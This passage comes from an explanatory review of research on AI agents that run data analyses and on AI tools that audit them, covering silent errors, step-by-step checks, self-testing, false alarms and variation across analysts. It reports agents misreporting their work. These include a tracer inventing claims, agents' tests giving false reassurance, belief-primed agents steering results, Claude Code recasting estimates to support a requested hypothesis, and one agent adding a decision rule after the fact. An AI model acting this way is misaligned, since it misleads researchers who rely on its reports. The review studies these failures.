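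The tracer probably missed this filter because it works through the items on the card, and the filter was not among them. In a test with a revised card, three scripts included a different filter that nobody had requested. The tracer's description did not reveal that filter either, although the critique identified it once fully and once partly. A researcher could cover this gap by asking for a list of every step that removes data, including steps she did not request.

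The descriptions also contained mistakes. Among 1,303 items, Hammad and Nojiri found 28 invented claims and 10 omissions. In all ten runs of one analysis, the tracer described objects that the code never defined. Hammad and Nojiri scored filter limits separately, and the tracer gave the complete rule in only 49 of 89 cases.

Clearer instructions prevented more of these mistakes than the review caught. With the original card, a model more than twice as large as the small one made the top-quark mistakes about as often. When the card defined the nearest jet and stated the mass range as a filter, the larger model made none of those mistakes in ten runs.

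The system can also look for unclear instructions before anyone writes code and ask the researcher what she meant. But of the 208 questions one version asked, 143 were about choices already specified in the card and only 47 were about open ones, so a researcher would have had to read about four questions for each useful one.

### Checking each step while the analysis runs

RADAR, a system Yan and colleagues presented in September 2026, checks an agent's work during the analysis, so that a mistake has less chance to spread. A language model decides what to do, and the program around it compares many of those decisions with what the system has already observed in the data.

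The system first surveys the files. For each table or document, it records where the content came from and how much of it the survey covered. It then picks out the files that seem relevant to the question and passes them and the record to the agent.

The agent acts through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running a database query or submitting an answer. Each operation has a fixed form. For example, a query must name the tables it uses and the table it creates. The system then records the result, including its columns and number of rows. If a later query uses that table, the program can look up what it contains.

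Before a query runs, the program rejects any column name that does not exist. It also checks whether the query combines two tables of several rows each without a rule for pairing the rows. If so, it prompts the agent to supply a rule or confirm that every combination is intended. After the query runs, the program warns the agent if a filter or merge returned no rows and provides some information about the values involved. The agent may still accept the empty result, since sometimes no rows match.

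The rule for filters is stricter about evidence. The program rejects a filter value that it has not seen only if it has a complete list of the column's values, which requires

0 < d ≤ τ, and a list of exactly d different values

where d is the number of different values in the column, ignoring blanks, and τ is the longest list the system will collect. In the earlier example of a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada", d = 2, and the system rejects a filter for "United States" once it has listed both values. It lets the filter through if it has seen only some of the rows, or if the column has too many different values to list. The rule therefore avoids rejecting correct filters at the price of missing some wrong ones.

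Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, the agent whose silent failures they had audited. Over the same 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors to DS-STAR's 405 and failed to return a result in 24 cases, compared with 84. On the 104 KramaBench tasks, RADAR's model fees were $1.16, compared with $3.47 for DS-STAR. RADAR also scored higher, at 0.723, not far below the human experts' 0.768.

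| Silent errors as a share of delivered results | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| All silent errors | 41.8% | 28.1% |

More than a quarter of RADAR's results were therefore still wrong and carried no warning. Errors of scope or selection hardly fell. If a researcher asks for sales in the European Union and the agent includes Norway, every value in the filter exists and every table has the right columns, so the program detects no error.

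It would probably accept the clinic merge as well. The merge pairs rows by a proper rule, the person's number, and returns plenty of rows. None of the checks described treats extra rows as a fault, although the record would show that the table had grown from 100 rows to 120, so an auditor could find the mistake quickly. The checks on queries also apply only to SQL, so an agent that filtered the same table in Python could avoid them.

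Both the checks and the initial survey of the data contributed to the improvement. When Yan and colleagues switched off the checks, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they kept the checks but removed most of the survey, silent errors rose to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR made. An agent makes fewer mistakes when it has examined the data properly beforehand, and the checks depend on the observations it collects.

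### When an agent checks its own work

RADAR's rules cover only a few common situations, whereas an agent can write tests for any analysis, and many already do. But *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026), a study of engineering code, shows how often those tests give false reassurance. It used 17 tasks from finite element analysis, in which engineers calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. The agents received detailed specifications and could run and revise their code before submitting it.

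The code failed an independent comparison with correct results in 249 runs, about 27% of those that ended with a submission. Hamdi and colleagues examined how the agents had checked these submissions. In 73.1% of the failures, the agent's tests covered too few situations. In 70.3%, it relied on generic checks that wrong code can easily pass. Such a check might confirm that a structure with no load stays still. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code. Many runs had more than one of these problems.

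These percentages also come from an automated audit. Three language models classified each of the 249 failures, and a fourth decided when they disagreed, which happened in 145 cases. But the broad pattern matches the experiment with human programmers, who also tended to run general checks instead of targeted ones.

Hamdi and colleagues then had one agent write the code and another test it. The tester received the specification and a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read, and wrote its tests from the specification. It told the coder which tests had failed and what seemed to be wrong, but did not share the tests. Only the tester could submit the final code. Separating the agents this way makes it less likely that an error in the code will carry over into the tests, though both agents could still misread the specification in the same way.

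With this arrangement, the probability that three attempts at a task would all be correct was 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for a single agent. But the pair consisted of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and none of the single agents used either model, so the better models may account for some or all of the improvement.

The study does give another reason to separate the jobs, because the model that was best at writing code was not the best at testing it. When models had only one attempt and could not run anything, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code most often (87.1% of the time), but only 49.9% of its tests accepted correct code and rejected all the faulty versions. GPT-6 Astra was slightly worse at writing code (82.4%) and much better at testing it (82.6%). A lab that chooses an auditing model by its programming score could easily choose the wrong one.

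### Looking for known mistakes

Another way to judge an AI auditor is to give it research with known faults. The Institute for Replication took a related approach in its 2025 AI Replication Games, which compared three kinds of team on published social science: people working alone, people assisted by AI, and teams led by AI. The analysis files, in I4Replication's *Reproducibility, Coding‑Error Detection & Robustness*, cover the errors that teams found, how often they reproduced the results and how long they took. The AI models used then are now out of date, but the design is still useful because AI could help a human auditor without being able to replace her.

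*Can AI do replications?* (2026), a blog post by Michael Wiebe, describes a smaller and more detailed test. In an earlier critique, Wiebe had found ten problems in a 2021 economics paper by Moretti on whether inventors produce more patents when they work in larger clusters. For each problem, he gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the paper and the code, and asked whether the method was sound and whether the code carried it out. He also tried Refine, a service that reviews whole papers, and graded every answer out of 10.

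| Problem | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated the previous row as the previous year | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong design for studying inventors who moved | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Subtracted one city's figures from another's | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Faulty measures of citations | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Left necessary terms out of a regression | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Filled gaps in the data incorrectly | 7 | 2 | 0 |
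| Misunderstood what a longer time unit could test | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong cluster size, no adjustment for coauthors | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjusted twice for team size | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Merges that give different data on each run | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

Both GPT models found the merges and the subtraction across cities, both of which a reader can recognise from the code alone. The script computed changes over time without first sorting the rows by city, so it sometimes subtracted one city's figures from another's. The models did worse when they had to connect information from different places. Neither noticed that the measure of citations per patent undid its own adjustment for coauthors. Noticing this requires looking up how another file defines the variables.

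The two models also did badly on misconceptions. The paper varied the time unit to deal with inventors who produced no patents in some years. This cannot work because those inventors are missing from the data in every version, and neither model fully identified the problem.

The two GPT models had almost the same average but missed different things. GPT-5.2 found that the code added 0.00001 to the number of citations before taking the logarithm. This makes a patent's first citation count about 17 times as much as its second, and it reverses the sign of the estimated effect. GPT-5.4 missed this but found the omitted regression terms, which GPT-5.2 had found in an earlier session but not in this one. Keeping the better answer to each question would have given an average of 7.2, so it seems worthwhile to run more than one model, or the same model more than once.

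Instructions can also mislead an auditor. Wiebe's prompt gave the example of code that works only if every inventor appears in every year. GPT-5.2 then found code that fills in missing years and wrongly treated it as applying to all the results, when it applied to only one table. A checklist could mislead an auditor in the same way if one of its examples resembles something harmless in the code.

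This evidence comes from one paper, and the person who graded the GPT models' answers had found the problems himself. He also pointed the models to one result at a time, which an auditor could not do as precisely with an unfamiliar project. He concludes that such models are useful for a first pass or as an independent check.

AI auditors have improved quickly since then. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured what share of errors they find in a benchmark of policy evaluation research. The best models found about 30% in early 2025 and five out of six by February 2026. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in the part of the benchmark with single errors. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

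If that result holds for ordinary research code, missed errors may soon be a smaller problem than false reports of errors. It may not hold for problems like Wiebe's hardest ones, which a specialist found only by studying the paper closely. A high detection rate also doesn't show that a tool makes few false reports, since a tool that flagged every line as wrong would find every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott checked whether reported errors were real, but with an earlier model than the one that found 99%.

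### False alarms

A list of 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers, published in November 2026, started a debate about whether software can do the auditing. The people who compiled it report, on Casey Handmer's website, that they indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and checked thousands more thoroughly. They say they found nearly 1,000 major errors in highly cited papers, and that most are still uncorrected. If they are right, the results strongly support automated auditing, because no human team could check so many papers and an error in a widely cited paper can spread to others.

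Durrett objects that these numbers make the audit look more thorough than it was. Most of the 50,000 papers were only screened for things like plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and the screening found very little. The 872 errors came from 659 papers (the 200 most cited and 459 that the compilers added later), an average of 1.3 major errors per paper.

He also argues that many of the errors are the AI's own, and that experts recognised them quickly. His colleague Paul Torrey, who rejected the first claim on the list, had co-written a paper criticising the statement in question. Durrett supports using AI to correct the literature, but writes that in this case people have spent their time fixing the AI's mistakes.

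Torrey checked only a few claims, so his criticism does not show how much of the list is wrong. If only a quarter of the claims were correct, the list would still contain 218 real errors, but specialists would have to examine all 872 claims to find them. At half an hour each, that would take 436 hours. The compilers could settle much of the dispute by having independent specialists judge a random sample of 50 claims before anyone works through the rest.

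*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a similar project, a checker built on GPT-5 that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Human experts did check this project's results, and they confirmed 83.2% of the 316 reported mistakes they examined. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as a mismatch between a paper's claims and its reported results, and ignored matters of judgement such as novelty. The first claim on the astrophysics list concerned whether simulations matched observations well enough, which is much harder to call right or wrong.

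Researchers can often settle an alleged mistake in analysis code quickly by running a test. If a tool reports that a merge has duplicated patients, they can count the rows in a minute. A lab could require its auditing tool to supply such a test with every warning, and look first at the warnings whose tests the code fails. This would not work for a warning that the analysis adjusted for the wrong variable. The code can show which variables the analysis used, but someone who knows the field has to decide whether they were the right ones.

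## When sound code still supports different conclusions

Two scripts can load, merge and model the data correctly yet produce opposite results. If they differ only in their analytic choices, a code audit cannot resolve the disagreement because neither contains an error.

In a pilot study for *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 Claude Code agents separately analysed ten years of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. One question was whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both can be right if the price rises. For example, if people trade 100 shares at $200 in one year and 70 shares at $400 in a later year, the number of shares traded falls by 30%, but their value rises by 40%, from $20,000 to $28,000. An auditor could check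 every line of both scripts and still not know which answer to report until somebody decides what "volume" should mean.

### Human teams with the same data

Researchers learned how large this problem is by giving the same data to many human teams. In a 2018 study described in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 29 teams examined whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (2023) reports that 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one brain imaging dataset, and that no two prepared the images the same way.

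In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues had 161 researchers in 73 teams use the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, not one. The data included six measures of policy support, in areas from pensions to housing, and more than one measure of immigration. Immigration could reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions, so two teams could get different results on these outcomes without contradicting each other. *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) answers that the study was meant to recreate a common situation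 in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points seem right. A more precise question would remove some of the disagreement, but researchers often start with a vague one, and so do people who give instructions to AI agents.

A larger project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data behind it. It concluded that readers should not assume that a result from one analysis would hold up under others.

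### 480 scripts for one task

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested whether language models vary in the same way, using 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine 12 yearly files, identify people who had been in the same post before, calculate each organisation's reappointment rate for each year, and fit a regression of that rate on the number of appointments. Six models from three companies received the instructions either all at once or in five steps, at four temperature settings. Each model did the task ten times under each combination of these conditions, for a total of 480 attempts.

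*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word or piece of a word. At a temperature of 1, the model sometimes picks less likely words. At zero, it should always pick the most likely one, so the same prompt should produce the same script. But small numerical differences in how a company's computers process a request can still change a word, which can change the words that follow. Cui and Alexander found that results could differ between runs even at temperature zero.

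The estimates fell into clusters, which suggests that a few decisions caused most of the variation. Cui and Alexander traced the differences to how the scripts prepared the data. For example, the scripts ordered tied records differently, which changed the appointment that counted as a person's first. They also differed in whether they kept records with no organisation, a case the instructions did not cover. Only about 56 records (1.5%) lacked one, but a script that keeps them may treat them as one extra organisation each year, which could add up to 12 data points to a regression with only about 200.

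Some of the differences were closer to mistakes than to choices. For instance, a few models left out some of the yearly files, which a code audit should catch. The practical effect was also limited. Most runs showed no significant relationship, which matched a human analyst's result, though the slope was positive in some runs and negative in others. Only a few runs would have led a researcher to report a significant result.

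The models wrote their scripts without seeing any output, so they were not data-analysis agents. An agent might have noticed a missing file, but it could not have learned from an error message how to treat a missing organisation. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times, with models from at least two companies, and looking at all the results.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

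Some variation between runs is accidental, but a researcher's beliefs can also push an agent's choices in one direction. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* tested this on four disputed questions: the effects of immigration on support for welfare, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. The researchers gave each Claude Code agent a short paragraph stating a belief, such as a favourable or an unfavourable view of immigration. They also gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and did not tell any agent to look for a particular result.

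Each agent tried statistical models ten at a time, looking at the results after each batch, until it had tried 100. It then chose one as its finding. Each question had 20 agents for each of the two beliefs, which gave 160 final analyses in total.

The findings followed the beliefs on all four questions. The immigration analyses estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The two groups of agents differed by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points among 42 human teams with known views on immigration. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship, the agents' averages still differed by 0.8 points.

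According to the agents' logs, those with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when each picked its final analysis. In one case, two agents saw nearly the same negative estimate, and each responded in a way that a competent social scientist could defend. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took the estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them.

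The measure of immigration mattered most. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country (the stock) tended to give negative estimates, while those that used new arrivals (the flow) tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration belief used flows more often than the other group.

### How reviewers judged these analyses

An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and the gaps above come only from those 137. This pass rate is somewhat inflated because another agent had already checked the statistical methods and repaired some of them.

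Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged each of 40 analyses, and a majority of the three passed 31. But the reviewers often disagreed with one another. The researchers measured their agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is 1 if two reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict:

AC1 = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of analyses on which two reviewers agree, and c is the share expected by chance. In AC1, c is 2p(1 − p) for pass-or-fail judgements, where p is the average pass rate. The reviewers passed 69% of analyses on average, so c is about 0.43. Their AC1 was 0.30, so they agreed on about 60% of the analyses.

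That is very low. Two reviewers who each passed 69% of the analyses at random would agree 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). The researchers preferred AC1 to the more common Cohen's kappa because kappa can be low when most items pass, even if reviewers usually agree. But here the reviewers did not usually agree, so their majority verdicts are weak evidence that the analyses on both sides were sound.

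The human and AI reviewers also saw only a structured summary of each analysis (its outcome, sample, model and adjustments), not the code. A script with the faulty clinic merge would have passed if its summary looked reasonable. The experiment shows that a reader of the final report can rarely tell that an agent picked it from 100 candidates, but some of the 137 scripts may still have had coding errors.

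### Agents compared with human teams

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, which also used the data on immigration and social policy. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 human teams from the study by Breznau and colleagues. Claude Code reported 1,058 estimates and Codex 359. In all three groups, most estimates were not significantly different from zero. The agents' estimates for jobs, unemployment and income differences were distributed much like the human teams', but both agents differed clearly from the human teams when they combined several policies into one scale.

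Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both Claude Code and Codex.

Several differences in design could explain why beliefs mattered so much in one experiment and so little in the other:

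| | Forking paths experiment | Comparison with human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | For and against immigration | Against immigration and none stated |
| How agents chose analyses | In ten rounds, using earlier results | From a plan written beforehand |
| What the researchers compared | One chosen result per run | The average of all results in a run |
| Main models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

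Two opposing beliefs should produce a larger gap than one belief and no belief. The chance to react to results probably matters too, since the agents in the forking paths experiment hardly differed in their first round. Averaging all the results in a run also removes the effect of choosing a favourite at the end. The model seems less likely to explain the difference, because the forking paths researchers found a similar gap with GPT-5.4, but newer models may be harder to sway. With only 20 runs per condition, Alizadeh and colleagues could also have missed a small effect. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

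Asking an AI agent for a particular result affects its conclusions more than telling it whether a hypothesis is plausible. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed their conclusions only modestly. Telling them to search hard for supporting results raised the share of runs that backed the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, compared with telling them it was implausible. An AI auditor rejected many of these runs, but this did not eliminate the effect.

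When Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 without that request. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, so its conclusions shifted mostly because it described the estimates differently. An auditor who checked only the code and the numbers would have found little wrong.

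Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. In 12 of the 20 runs, Claude Code's plan did not specify which results would count as support. But 18 runs supported the hypothesis, including at least ten of those 12 and at least six of the eight with a rule, so missing rules can't be the whole explanation. In one run, the agent introduced a new rule afterwards and declared support because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. A researcher would do better to write the rule herself before the agent starts, then check the agent's conclusion against it.

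### Reporting the spread

One remedy is to run many reasonable analyses and report how much their results vary. The forking paths study did this for the immigration question with 4,392 analyses that had passed the AI review, at a cost of about $100. About 71% of the estimates were negative. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so a reader who saw only one paper's interval would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

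The researchers also propose an *m-value*, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

One human team, for example, reported a strongly significant negative effect. About 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result at least as negative, so its m-value was 0.03. Of all the human results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if teams picked analyses at random from the agents' collection. The researchers see this as a sign of selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some results may look extreme only because the agents' collection was incomplete.

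*When AI Analysts Disagree* applied a similar approach to ten published papers, at $28 to $96 each. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten, so every paper would have passed a re-run. They then ran alternative analyses that a separate agent had judged valid. The share that kept both the direction and the significance of the published result ranged from 0% to 78% across the papers. In one paper, the result held in 58% of analyses that used the published definition of the outcome but in only 2% of those that used another, so the definition is the choice to examine before relying on that paper.

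The percentages are harder to interpret. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman had Claude Code vary the analysis in one of her own papers, and it summarised the results by counting how many were significant. She objects that the alternative analyses are not a random sample of any population, so the share that are significant has no clear meaning. Suppose ten analyses use the stock of immigrants and give negative estimates, while ten use the flow and give positive ones, so half the estimates are negative. If an agent then runs each stock analysis in three slightly different versions, 30 of 40 estimates are negative, even though we have learned nothing new about immigration.

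The spread can also be too narrow, because agents overlook options. All 150 agents in the stock market study fitted a straight-line trend. None used relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had used in an earlier study of similar questions, though the wording of the agents' instructions may have discouraged it. To measure market efficiency, all the Claude Opus agents chose one statistic and 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents chose another, so a researcher who used only one of these models would have seen much less disagreement. A fixed list of choices also misses some options. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from agents' work in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* did not fit the researchers' list.

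Agents should also work separately. In the stock market study, written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of results. The results moved much closer together after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but largely because the agents copied those reports. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, so the agreement is not evidence that either measure is better.

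A researcher with a small budget can check whether a conclusion holds without thousands of runs. According to *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (2021), one extra analyst, or a handful, is often enough for this, though measuring how much the results vary takes more. If the first alternative analysis reverses the result, she already knows that the result is fragile, but she learns less if it agrees.

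### Fixing choices before seeing results

The other remedy is to commit to the main choices in advance, so that neither the researcher nor the agent can choose an analysis because of the result it gives. Zhu and colleagues' HLER workflow does this with the first two of its three human approvals, while fixed code handles the data and the estimates.

They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three modern health surveys and a set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China. The main experiment had 100 runs with the restrictions and 100 without, and another 80 runs tested the parts of the workflow separately. Three experts graded each run on whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal argument was credible, and whether the report was consistent with its own results.

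The critical failure rates mentioned earlier, 72% without the restrictions and 16% with them, don't measure quite the same thing, because only the restricted runs had a researcher who could refuse to approve the study. In one restricted run, the system compared rural and urban residents before and after a rural health insurance scheme to see whether the scheme had reduced inflammation. This design works only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, and they were not. Early drafts understated the problem, and the researcher eventually refused to approve the study. Zhu and colleagues counted this run as a success because the workflow had stopped a bad claim.

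The experts' separate grades show how much this matters:

| Share of runs | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as a critical failure | 72% | 16% |
| Causal argument not credible | 69% | 35% |
| Report inconsistent | 71% | 22% |
| Question not feasible with the data | 63% | 17% |

Among the 100 restricted runs, 35 lacked a credible causal argument, but only 16 counted as failures. So at least 19 runs had a serious flaw but were not counted as failures, presumably because the researcher withheld approval. If she withheld it in exactly 19 runs, 16 of the 81 approved studies (20%) were failures. By the experts' grades, the restrictions roughly halved the rate of weak causal arguments, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the drop in the failure rate from 72% to 16%. A researcher who refused every study would have a failure rate of zero, so the number of sound studies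 a workflow produces also matters.

The grading may also have favoured the restricted runs. The experts were not supposed to know which workflow had produced each study, but a record that ended with a human refusal could only have come from the restricted one.

The 80 additional runs separated the effects of the fixed code and the human approvals, with 20 runs in each condition:

| Critical failures | With human approvals | Without human approvals |
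|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

The right-hand column is the most useful because nobody could withhold approval in those runs. Fixed code alone cut failures from 14 of 20 runs to 7 of 20. That drop is promising, but with so few runs it could be partly luck. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two restrictions may work better together, but they consider this result exploratory.

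It is unclear how the fixed code helped. The experts named data processing or broken code as the main problem in only one of the 72 failures in the main unrestricted runs. Invented references or other fabricated content accounted for 21, and the rest involved misinterpreted results, unworkable questions or weak causal arguments. A code audit would have missed most of these. But the experts graded the research output, so they may have overlooked silent failures in the scripts.

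The experiment also didn't test whether two restricted runs on the same question would agree. Committing to a choice prevents a researcher from picking whichever analysis gives the result she wants, but it doesn't make the choice correct. She will find growth if she commits to measuring trading volume in dollars, and decline if she commits to counting shares.

She can get around this by fixing a list of options instead of a single one. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, an agent decided which alternatives were valid, and which significance test to use, before anyone had seen an estimate. The workflow then ran a set of the valid combinations. Much depends on that agent's judgement, however. In three of the ten papers, it rated the published main choice as invalid. Human experts might not have agreed, since the reviewers in the forking paths experiment often disagreed about what counts as a major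 error.
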